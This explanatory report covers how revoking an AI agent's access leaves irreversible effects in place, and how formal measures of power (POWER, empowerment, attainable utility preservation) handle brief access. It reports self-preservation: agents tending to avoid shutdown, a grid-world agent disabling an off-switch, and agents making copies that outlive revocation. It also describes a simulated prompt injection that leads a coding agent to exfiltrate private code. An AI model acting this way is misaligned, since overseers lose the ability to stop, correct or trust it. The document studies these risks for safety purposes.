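# Irreversible consequences of revocable AI agent access, and how to measure the power such access gives

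## What ending an agent's access stops and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that produces text and also takes actions such as editing files, querying databases, sending messages and making payments. It acts for a person or organisation, called the principal, who grants it the access it needs for those actions. Most such access is revocable, meaning someone other than the agent can withdraw the permission, credentials or funds.

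Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a credential that works for one hour and allows payments to suppliers from one account. In the first minute, the agent sends $8,000 to the wrong supplier, and nobody notices. The credential expires on time and the agent's later payment requests fail, but the supplier still has the $8,000.

That payment is a lasting effect, meaning a change that an agent makes while it has access and that remains after the access ends. Withdrawing access (revocation) blocks later actions but does not by itself reverse earlier ones.

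### How access begins and ends

On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a person or program can take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, for a session. The temporary credentials for a role last one hour by default, and an administrator can raise that to up to 12 hours.

AWS's *IAM temporary delegation* describes how a customer gives an outside vendor's product temporary access. The product need not be an AI agent, but the mechanics would be the same for one. The vendor sends a request that lists the permissions it wants and for how long. The customer approves it, denies it or forwards it to an administrator. If the request is approved, the vendor gets temporary credentials that expire automatically at the end of the approved period. The longest period is 12 hours, or 4 if the approver has signed in as the account's root user, the owner's login.

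A customer who wants the access to end sooner can revoke it by hand. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes a short procedure in which the customer finds the request in the console, chooses to revoke it, and confirms. The session ends immediately, a log records the revocation, and any work that relied on the access stops, though requests already in progress are a harder case. The procedure does not reverse anything the vendor has already changed. Customers also cannot revoke a request that the root user approved, so for those requests they have to rely on the four-hour cap.

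AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that these credentials stay valid until they expire and can't themselves be revoked, but that AWS checks their permissions at every request. Revoking access therefore means changing those permissions. For a role, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, AWS attaches a policy that denies every action to any session that began before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it, which gives the policy time to spread. Sessions opened later work normally. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that changes to a role's permissions may not take effect for a few minutes. These changes affect only later requests, so they don't undo the purchasing agent's payment, which passed the same check an hour earlier.

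It can also be hard to say when access has ended. Some organisations grant staff elevated access for a fixed window, and AWS cautions that a session opened just before the window closes may stay valid beyond it. A vendor with temporary delegated access can use it to create a new role that persists after the temporary access expires, if the customer approved this in the request. AWS requires a boundary on what such a role may do, but the vendor still has access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, points out that long-running agent tasks may outlive their first access token, so designers need secure ways to refresh tokens and prompt ways to revoke them. An agent's tenure, which is how long it holds or can expect to hold its access, may therefore be much longer than the lifetime of any one credential.

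Some controls limit how much an agent can spend as well as how long its access lasts. *Process payment credentials from an agent*, by the payments company Stripe, describes a "shared payment token" that Stripe was offering in private preview. The agent collects payment details from a buyer and issues the token to one seller, with a currency, a maximum amount equal to the transaction total, and an expiry time. In the sample record in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, the token expires exactly 24 hours after creation, and separate fields record the amount captured so far and, if the token has been deactivated, when and why.

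The agent can revoke the token at any time, and the seller cannot create a payment with a revoked token. But once the seller has used the token to complete a payment, revoking it does not affect that payment, and a refund is a separate event. The seller's use of the token is the commit point, the moment after which a requested action takes effect and nobody can simply withhold it. In Stripe's scheme, that moment depends on the seller and may come seconds or hours after the agent issued the token.

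Approvals require a person to agree to an action before the commit point. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes a range of arrangements in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). At one end, a human reviews every action. Further along, the agent runs by itself and needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a preset amount. At the far end, a human only observes, perhaps auditing the agent's actions afterwards. The timing of a check matters more than the number of checks. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint placed after payment or message delivery "records consent too late".

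### Restorable, compensable, irreversible

How much the $8,000 matters depends on what someone can do about it afterwards. The vocabulary for this comes largely from databases. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its version to the "saga" pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga runs a long job as a series of steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with another that counteracts it if the job later fails. The paper also distinguishes the agent's context and accumulated information, which an operator can always roll back by truncating the context, from the state of the outside world, which an operator can roll back only in part.

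Three terms describe that second state:

- An action is **restorable** if someone can afterwards put the earlier state back exactly.
- An action is **compensable** if nobody can erase it but someone can make it good at a known and bounded cost. In the notation of *Revisable by Design*, an action $a$ has no exact inverse, but there is a further action $\mathrm{comp}(a)$ such that doing both leaves the world in an acceptable state.
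- An action is **irreversible** if nobody with the authority and means to try can either restore its effect or make it good.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' tool calls on a finer, five-class scale, sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the principal must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's intervention, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. The third means that a backup alone is not enough, since it can restore a file but cannot undo a disclosure.

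Waghmare and Sufi note that the existence of a refund or delete command does not show that an action's consequences are bounded, and that a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives. For example, a supplier might return the $8,000 after three weeks, but the company could have missed payroll in the meantime.

Which of these labels fits an action depends on who is trying to undo it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through graphical interfaces, gives completed financial settlements as an example of irreversible actions, while *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that banks can void fraudulent transactions. Both are reasonable, because software clicking through a payment screen has no way to recall a settled transfer, but a bank sometimes does. Waghmare and Sufi judge each call by the authority that the acting principal already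 has, so they put calls that need an outside process for recovery in a separate class, "hard to recover". The definition of irreversible given above is stricter and covers a transfer only if the bank can't reverse it either.

Whether an action is reversible can also change over time. Deleting a database is reversible while a complete backup exists and irreversible once the last backup expires, even if nobody does anything in between.

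Those who could undo an agent's action may not want to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of online merchants, who would struggle to predict demand if customers' agents could reverse orders at highly variable rates, and adds that reviewing requests to undo actions takes human or AI labour. Some actions, such as a robot physically injuring someone, cannot be undone and can only be prevented or compensated for.

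Outsiders will often be unable to tell which label applies. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found the mediation of agents' tools clearly visible in 40 and means of recovery clearly visible in 2. Because they reviewed only public material, these counts are weak evidence about what controls exist in private.

### Five actions after revocation

The table takes five things an agent might do with an hour of access and asks what is left when the hour is over.

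| Action | What remains after revocation | Who might reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract | The obligation, if the contract binds the principal | The other party, by agreeing to cancel; in some cases a court |
| Moving funds | The money in the recipient's account | The recipient, by a refund; a bank or card issuer, for as long as its rules allow |
| Deploying code | The new version, still running, and whatever it has written or sent | Whoever controls releases, for the version; the owners of the affected systems, for the rest |
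| Deleting data | The gap | Anyone with a complete backup and permission to write it back, until the backup expires |
| Publishing information | Copies, and what readers now know | The platform can take down the original; nobody can recall what people have read |

The first two rows depend heavily on contract and payment law. For publishing, Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the message, because deletion prevents new readers but doesn't affect people who have already read it.

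Rolling back code involves two separate jobs, restoring the previous version and dealing with what the new version did while it ran. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says operators should test the restoration procedure in advance. They may need the old configuration, the matching versions of tools and interfaces, the routing settings, any migration steps, and perhaps a snapshot of the agent's memory. If the new version wrote to external systems, recovery may also require compensating transactions there. Some side effects cannot be reversed, and the paper advises identifying the actions that cause them before switching the update on.

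Suppose an agent deploys a faulty pricing module to an online shop, and the module runs for 40 minutes, sells 300 items at a tenth of their price and emails a confirmation to each buyer. Revoking the agent's access does not stop the module, because it would normally run under the shop's own permissions. Restoring the previous version stops it in a minute or so, and the shop can restore its price list exactly if it kept a copy. The 300 sales remain, but they are probably compensable, since the shop can honour them or cancel and refund them. Sources disagree about the emails. *Task-State Governance* accepts a cancellation message as compensation for an erroneous notification, whereas the scale of Waghmare and Sufi classes an intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if another message follows.

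### Two ways to measure an agent's power

Power, loosely, is how much an agent could bring about if it tried. People estimating it for an agent with revocable access could look at two rather different quantities.

The first is tenure, meaning how long and how securely an agent holds its access. On this measure, an agent has more power if it holds the same access for a year rather than an hour, and less if its principal can cut it off at any moment. A tenure discount lowers an estimate of an agent's power because its access is brief or revocable. The reasoning is that an agent that may lose its access tomorrow can't count on carrying out a long plan, and that a principal who sees something going wrong can stop it.

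The second is the set of irreversible actions open to the agent before anyone ends its access. IMDA uses the term "action-space" for the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. This measure includes only the actions in that space whose effects nobody could reverse or make good, weighted by the size of those effects. An hour of access therefore counts as much as a year if the agent could take the same irreversible actions in either period.

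Ranking agents by how long their access lasts can give the opposite order from ranking them by the irreversible actions they could take. An assistant that can read a company's internal handbook for a year, but can't write or send anything, has much longer access than a maintenance agent with one hour in which it could delete the customer database and every backup. Yet the maintenance agent ranks far higher by irreversible actions. The two measures will agree in many ordinary cases, since more time usually means more chances to do something permanent.

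Practical guidance already treats reversibility as a factor in risk. IMDA lists it among the factors that determine the risk from an agent's actions, along with the scope of those actions and the agent's autonomy. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, says the risk of agent failures depends on the stakes of the actions, their reversibility and what the agent's architecture enables it to do. But risk differs from power because it includes how likely the agent is to do harm, and a very powerful agent could be very unlikely to do any.

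The evidence needs to show whether revocable access is a reason to lower an estimate of an agent's power, and whether the irreversible actions open to the agent are a better guide to that power than its tenure. The answers depend largely on how much the agent can do before its access is revoked, and how much of that people can put right in practice. But tenure might also give an agent some kind of power that no list of irreversible actions would capture.

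## Formal measures of power applied to access that will end

Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several exact definitions of power, and how much power an agent loses when its access is brief or revocable depends on which definition is used. Each applies to an agent that will soon be unable to act, though none deals with credentials or payment tokens. With a few assumptions, they can be used to calculate how large a tenure discount should be.

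### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Its measure, POWER, applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number for how good it is to be there. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

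The calculation for a state $s$ goes as follows:

1. Draw a goal $R$ at random from some distribution over goals.
2. Work out $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, the total discounted reward the agent would collect from $s$ if it pursued that goal as well as possible.
3. Subtract $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$ already, because the agent has no control over where it starts.
4. Multiply by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards.
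5. Average the result over all the goals.

In symbols:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, it collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, it picks the better one, so POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. With $n$ such states, POWER is $n/(n+1)$. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the expected highest reward over all states, and that an agent reaches this maximum if it can get to any state in one step and remain there.

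An agent's POWER depends partly on whether it can stay in the states it reaches. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can visit a second state but must leave at the next step. If the second state is the better one, the agent can collect that state's reward only every other step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, POWER is about 0.58, compared with 0.67 if the agent could stay.

Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and they can represent revocation the same way. Once access is revoked, the agent has no choices, so its POWER is 1/2 under uniform rewards, the same as if it had never had a choice. But its POWER before revocation depends on which terminal states it could reach. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the "game over" state preserves the final configuration of the game, so dying in a different position leads to a different terminal state.

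Another of their examples is closer to brief access. An agent takes two actions, lands in one of five terminal states, and can do nothing after that. If the agent knows which actions lead where, its POWER (in the limit as $\gamma \to 1$) is the expected maximum of the five states' rewards, which is 5/6 if each reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent needs only two actions to reach this value because the terminal state is permanent.

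Another theorem applies when the agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step. The POWER of the two states then differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is at most 0.01. A big jump in POWER therefore has to involve a move that the agent cannot immediately undo. The theorem covers only what the agent can undo. After revocation the agent can undo nothing, but the principal may be able to undo a great deal, so a calculation for revocable access needs a separate term for the principal.

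### An agent that may lose access after any action

The following example, original to this report, applies the definition of POWER to a purchasing agent that decides which of nine suppliers holds a company's standing order.

- There are nine outcomes, one per supplier. Each goal gives them independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent collects the reward of the current outcome at every step, before and after revocation.
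- The agent acts once for certain and can pick any of the nine. Before each later action it loses its access for good with probability $h$.
- When access ends, the agent's last choice persists forever with probability $q$. Otherwise the company returns to its usual supplier, which is one of the nine and serves as the default outcome.

An agent with permanent access would pick the best supplier for its goal and keep it, so its POWER is 0.9, the expected value of the best of nine draws. An agent that never had access gets the default, so its POWER is 0.5. Permanent access therefore adds 0.4, and we want to know how much of that gain an agent with revocable access has.

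In POWER, the $t$-th step from now carries a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. The agent still has the access it needs to decide the outcome at that step with probability $(1-h)^{t-1}$. Multiplying these and adding up over all steps gives the part of the future, by weight, that the agent controls directly:

$$w = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t-1}(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

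The remaining $1-w$ comes after revocation, and there the agent's choice still holds with probability $q$. Since $q$ is the same for every supplier, the agent can't do better than to pick its favourite each time. Its share of the permanent holder's advantage is

$$w + (1-w)\,q$$

and its POWER is $0.5 + 0.4\,[\,w + (1-w)q\,]$.

Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 0.5$. The agent then gets two actions on average, and $w = 0.01/0.505$, or about 0.02.

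| Chance that the last choice persists ($q$) | Share of the permanent holder's advantage | POWER | Share divided by $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.508 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.516 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.547 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.704 | 26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 50 |

A tenure discount in its pure form credits the agent with $w$ and nothing else. One natural way to arrive at it is to lower the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-h)$, the usual adjustment for a process that might stop at any step. This is exactly right when $q = 0$. When everything persists, it understates the agent's advantage about fiftyfold. (The POWER figures themselves are less than a factor of two apart, because an agent with no access at all already scores 0.5.) The error grows quickly at first, too: if just one choice in fifty outlasts the agent's access, the true share is already double the discounted one.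 In general, the true share exceeds the discounted one by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{q\,\gamma h}{1-\gamma}$$

so for any given $q$ above zero, the discount misleads most when access is short and the future is long.

The share formula doesn't require nine outcomes or a uniform distribution, but its result depends heavily on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and the same $h$, $w$ rises to about 0.67, and what happens after revocation hardly matters. Someone using this method should choose $\gamma$ according to how much they care about the years after the agent has gone. If they set it to match the length of the agent's session, they assume from the start that the agent's lasting effects hardly matter.

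Giving every outcome the same $q$ is also a strong simplification. Suppose only one of the eight non-default suppliers insists on a binding contract ($q = 1$), while the company can drop any of the other seven as soon as it notices ($q = 0$). Plugging the average, 1/8, into the formula gives about 0.14 of the permanent holder's advantage. But an agent that knows which supplier is binding can do better by choosing it whenever the agent's goal ranks it above the default, and choosing the default otherwise. This gains the agent 1/6 over the default on average, or about 0.42 of the permanent holder's advantage. Using an average reversal rate could therefore make an agent look much less powerful than it is.

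Several other assumptions favour the conclusion that tenure matters little. Every outcome is available at the first action, so the agent never needs time to build up resources or complete a long project. The agent is certain to get its first action, whereas in practice a person might revoke access before then. The agent also knows exactly what each action does.

That last assumption is built into POWER, which averages over the best possible behaviour. Turner and colleagues point out that this gives odd results, since one of a person's possible actions is buying a winning lottery ticket. They define a second version that uses the best behaviour the agent knows about. In their example with five terminal states, an agent acting at random has a POWER of 1/2 under uniform rewards. One that knows how to reach three of the states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. An agent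 with an hour of access has less time to learn its environment than one with a year, which is a reason to lower the estimate of its power. The reduction would depend on how much the agent has left to learn, and has no particular connection to $w$.

The example also fixes $h$, so the agent can't act to keep its access. If it could make its access permanent, its share would rise to 1, a gain of $(1-w)(1-q)$. At $q = 0$ that is nearly the whole advantage, and at $q = 1$ it is zero. Turner and colleagues prove that for most goals, an agent maximising its average reward will tend to avoid ending up in any one given terminal state, and they infer that such agents would often avoid shutdown. In the supplier example, the incentive to avoid shutdown is weakest where the agent's choices are most permanent, because the agent can get what it wants before it is switched off, so an agent that doesn't resist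 revocation might still have a lot of power.

POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. A distribution that rewards only the shutdown state gives that state the highest POWER. The supplier example avoids this by making rewards depend on the supplier, not on whether the agent still has access. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems rarely behave optimally, so the figures above describe a simple model and are not estimates for any deployed agent.

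### Empowerment

An older measure does without goals altogether. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of the channel from its actions to its later observations. The idea is to treat the agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world, and a later state of the world as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the agent could send this way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the work on it, write the version for a particular starting state $r$ as

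$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(S; A \mid r)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S$ is what the agent observes afterwards, and $I$ is their mutual information, which is how much the observation reduces uncertainty about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so the measure describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it is likely to do.

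In a world without randomness, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate it with a grid maze in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the open, one step can take it to any of five cells, which gives 2.3 bits. In a corner, it can reach only three, which gives 1.6 bits. Two steps in the open allow 25 sequences of actions, but these lead to only 13 different cells, so empowerment is 3.7 bits. Stepping north and then south, for example, leaves the agent in the same cell as staying put twice.

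That makes empowerment well suited to measuring lasting effects, provided it is calculated from the state of the world after access has ended. In the supplier example, if all nine choices persist, the agent can leave the company in any of nine states, so its empowerment is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. If nothing persists, there is one possible state and empowerment is 0 bits. With $q = 0.1$, it is about 0.3 bits. The value of $h$ doesn't affect these results, because only the last choice survives.

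*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which links empowerment to measures of human power, uses the capacity from actions to the whole trajectory of states. An agent that freely chose a supplier ten times in a row would score 31.7 bits on a trajectory measure, but 3.17 bits on a measure of the final state alone. Only the trajectory score grows with the length of the agent's access. Both are legitimate measures of power, but the final-state measure is the one needed to assess what remains after revocation.

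The original definition of empowerment, in *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), counts only influence that the agent can perceive through its own sensors, as distinct from what an outside observer would detect. An agent whose credentials have expired normally can't read the company's records, so its empowerment would be zero after revocation even if all nine contracts were binding. Salge and colleagues describe zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. Measuring lasting effects requires replacing the agent's observations with someone else's, such as the principal's.

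Measuring empowerment also requires choosing a horizon, the number of steps between the first action and the observation. Turner and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary. They describe a simple world in which empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as the horizon grows. For revocable access there is at least a principled choice, which is to observe the state after revocation, once the principal has had time to repair what it can.

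A more serious weakness of empowerment is that it measures how many different results an agent can produce, not how much they matter. An agent that can either delete a company's only customer database or leave it alone has 1 bit of empowerment, while an agent that can permanently choose one of nine subject lines for a newsletter has 3.17 bits. POWER has the same flaw if every outcome's reward comes from the same distribution, but one can instead choose a distribution in which goals differ far more over the database than over the newsletter. Empowerment cannot be adjusted this way because it does not use rewards.

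### Comparing what agents can bring about

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defines power without a discount factor or a horizon. Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events in which every path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy the agent could adopt produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. The agent's power depends on the set of lotteries it can choose from.

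Tarsney gives four ways to say that situation A confers more power than situation B:

- **Inclusion**: every lottery available in B is also available in A, and A offers at least one more.
- **Interiority**: B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, so that starting from any of them, A also allows every small shift of probability from one outcome to another.
- **Permuted inclusion** and **permuted interiority**: the same two relations after relabelling the outcomes, so that it doesn't matter which particular outcomes the agent can influence.

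None of these requires knowing what the agent wants. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, so it has one lottery left, and the same is true of an agent whose access has ended. Before revocation, the purchasing agent can aim for any supplier, and the final outcome is that supplier with probability $q$ and the default otherwise. The set of lotteries at a higher $q$ contains every set at a lower $q$, so a higher $q$ means more power by inclusion. At $q = 1$ the agent can bring about any of the nine outcomes with certainty, which Tarsney calls absolute power.

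The probability of revocation has no effect here. An agent guaranteed one action with permanent results has as much power over the final outcome as an agent that keeps its access forever. This conclusion is stronger than the one POWER gives, and it follows from valuing only final outcomes. If people also care which supplier the company uses in the meantime, the agent's time in control matters too, and $w$ measures that part.

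Longer tenure can still enlarge the set of lotteries, since some outcomes may take many steps to reach and the agent has more time to gather information. Tarsney points out that free information can never shrink the set, because the agent could always ignore it. In this framework, a tenure discount is therefore reasonable for exactly the outcomes the agent couldn't reach, or wouldn't know how to reach, in the time it has.

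In many pairs of situations, however, neither ranks above the other, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. The proof compares two options, illustrated here with nine outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other eight equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others (3/11 versus 1/11). An agent that finds eight outcomes fine and one terrible prefers the first option, because it can rule out the terrible one. An agent that wants one particular outcome and is indifferent among the others prefers the second, because it gives a 3/11 chance of that outcome, compared with 1/8 under the first.

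Real comparisons between brief and long access could easily have this structure. The maintenance agent could delete every backup in its one hour and so rule out a company's recovery from a disaster. An advisory agent with a year of access might make one business strategy rather more likely. Which agent has more power depends on what is at stake in each case, and a list of irreversible actions can't settle that until someone decides how much weight to give each action.

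The set of lotteries also depends on how other people behave. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each then has absolute power over the toppings, even though the others could object. The same reasoning applies to a principal who could reverse an agent's decisions but never does. In the supplier example, $q$ should therefore reflect how often the company would actually switch back, which might be much less often than its contracts and software allow.

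### Penalties on an agent's own power

Designers can use measures of power during training to reduce an agent's reward if it gains more power than its task requires. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) notes that earlier researchers had considered limiting side effects by minimising an agent's empowerment. Such a penalty has a gap just before access ends.

Suppose the purchasing agent knows that its next action is its last and that the result will be permanent. It can switch the company from supplier 3 to supplier 7, or leave things as they are. Either way, it will have no choices afterwards, and its POWER will be 0.5. A penalty on the difference in POWER between acting and not acting is therefore zero, even though switching would permanently change the company's supplier.

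Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner developed with colleagues, looks at one goal at a time. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which may be random and need not include the correct goal. For each of them the agent estimates $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the value it could still attain for that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and compares it with the value it could attain after doing nothing, written $\varnothing$. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences:

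$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

Switching from supplier 3 to supplier 7 adds 0.7 under a goal that gives supplier 7 a reward of 0.9 and supplier 3 a reward of 0.2, and subtracts 0.7 under a goal with the opposite rewards. These changes cancel in an average, so POWER shows no change. Attainable utility preservation averages their absolute values instead. The average absolute difference between two independent uniform draws from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so it registers an average change of 1/3 per goal (with values rescaled so that a constant reward of 1 counts as 1). If the switch persists only with probability $q$, the change is about $q/3$. The penalty therefore falls as the company gets better at undoing the agent's work, as it should in a measure of lasting effects.

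Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it. An ordinary learning agent took that route, while agents with the penalty reached the goal without trapping the crate. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce this behavior, even though nobody had told the agents that the crate mattered.

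Another grid world contained an off-switch that would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps. A version of the method that penalised only decreases in attainable value disabled the switch, because staying active increases what an agent can attain. A version that penalised increases as well as decreases left the switch alone when given a model that let it look several steps ahead. Relative reachability, a special case of the general method that penalises making states harder to reach, counts only decreases and also disabled the switch.

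The figure of 1/3 holds only if rewards still count after the agent's access ends. In the grid worlds, however, every auxiliary value dropped to zero once the episode was over. If a designer models revocation as the end of an episode, both terms in each difference are zero on the last action, and the method misses the new supplier just as a penalty on POWER does. The model has to include the world after revocation, even though the agent can no longer act in it.

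Delayed effects cause a similar error. The basic method compares acting with doing nothing for a single step. In the off-switch world, an agent that did nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it at once seemed to change very little. With Turner's discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary goal that rewards staying switched on, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. Simulating several more steps of inaction before the comparison fixed this. A designer could make the same mistake with an agent that schedules a deletion for next week, if the model includes the option to cancel it tomorrow even though the agent's access will have ended by then.

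## Arguments for measuring power by irreversible actions, and objections

Under the formal measures, a tenure discount misjudges an agent's power to the extent that the effects of the agent's choices outlast its access. But few companies will model an agent's whole environment before they issue a credential, so the discount could still be a sensible rule of thumb. That depends on how much revocation helps a principal in practice, and on whether counting irreversible actions has worse problems.

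### The case for a tenure discount

Nobody appears to have defended the tenure discount in print as a way to measure power, but there is a reasonable case for it. One reason is that revocation limits how many actions an agent can take. Suppose each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible loss. The chance of at least one such loss over $N$ actions is $1-0.999^N$, which is about 1% for ten actions and 63% for a thousand. An agent that loses its access after ten actions is therefore much safer than one that goes on to take a thousand.

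Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each spend up to $50,000 per purchase, for a company that tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered loss a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once and only the per-purchase limits applied, the average loss was 2.4 times what the company tolerates. A circuit breaker that halted every agent once observed losses reached $250,000 kept losses to 1.03 times that amount if it registered each loss instantly. With a delay of 50 time steps, as long as the buying spree itself, losses reached 2.2 times that amount. So revocation can limit repeated harmful actions, but only if someone notices the problem before the agents have finished acting.

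Revocation also lets the principal correct course after a bad decision by stopping the agent, working out what went wrong and giving better instructions to the agent or its replacement. This works well in situations that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls low-stakes in *Low stakes alignment*, where people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Ordering printer paper is low-stakes, but deleting the last backup of a database is not, because learning from the mistake won't bring the data back. In the framework of *Revisable by Design*, once an agent has taken an action that nobody can undo or compensate for, no better planner, prompt or model can fully satisfy a later instruction that conflicts with that action.

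Short-lived access can also make renewal depend on conduct. An agent with a one-hour credential needs a new one every hour, and the principal can refuse if the last hour went badly. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on persistent drives in AI agents, argues for time-limited and independently revocable authority, since an agent's behaviour can change after someone issues its credential. Regular renewals give the principal recent evidence about that behaviour, but someone has to review it, so a credential that renews automatically provides no check. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually with no mechanism to detect this. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with authority at all.

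Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives another reason to take revocation seriously. He separates the harm an AI system does with power it already has from active efforts to gain or keep power. In one of his examples, a system that runs an electrical grid is meant to supply two towns but supplies only one during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to hack into more computing resources or stop people from taking it off the grid. The power it already has therefore limits the damage, and it won't resist when people step in. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain such a problem before it threatened humanity as a whole.

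This is a good argument about the largest catastrophes, but it doesn't show that a revocable agent has little power. The agent's existing power limits the harm it can do, but that power might include cutting off a hospital in a storm. Brief access also doesn't rule out power-seeking. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include making backup copies and creating new AI systems, and an agent might need only minutes for either. Revoking the original credential doesn't stop a copy that runs somewhere the principal can't reach, so any list of irreversible actions should include making such a copy.

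The closest thing to a published measure of tenure is "authority-time", which *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes for experiments on how agents use permissions. It adds up the extra authority an agent holds during a task, so 20 minutes of write access counts twice as much as 10. In the paper's design, an agent starts with few permissions and leases more, drawing on a budget that refills over time. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Permissions with higher weights get shorter leases, for example at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

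A simulated attack illustrates the design. In it, a planted instruction tells a coding agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gained access to eight private repositories before the budget ran out, and kept access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, which is probably plenty of time to copy the code. A separate rule stopped the agent from publishing the code by forbidding any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The rule still applied after the agent lost access to the repositories, because their contents could remain in its context.

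Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits exposure rather than harm, since a disclosure can happen in seconds. They recommend forbidding any permission whose misuse nobody could undo, or requiring approval for each use. They also note that earlier schemes of this kind relied on employees wanting to avoid an audit. An agent has no such motive, so the system has to enforce the budget. This also weakens the argument from renewal, because the prospect of refusal may not change how the agent behaves, even though the principal can still refuse to renew.

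### Control mass

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, make the most direct case for looking at irreversible actions. They argue that societies stay governable by ensuring that no single point of failure can trigger irreversible harm, and that eliminating every error is neither possible nor necessary. Their examples include nuclear command systems and financial clearing.

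They start from a quantity called decision-energy density:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\mathrm{d}} = \lambda\,\iota\,\rho$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many decisions an agent makes per unit of time, $\iota$ is their average impact, and $\rho$ is their reach, meaning the number of processes or places in which each decision takes effect. To get the agent's control mass, they multiply by $\phi$, the fraction of its decisions that it may carry out without substantive reversal by anyone else:

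$$\mathcal{E}^{\mathrm{c}} = \mathcal{E}^{\mathrm{d}}\,\phi$$

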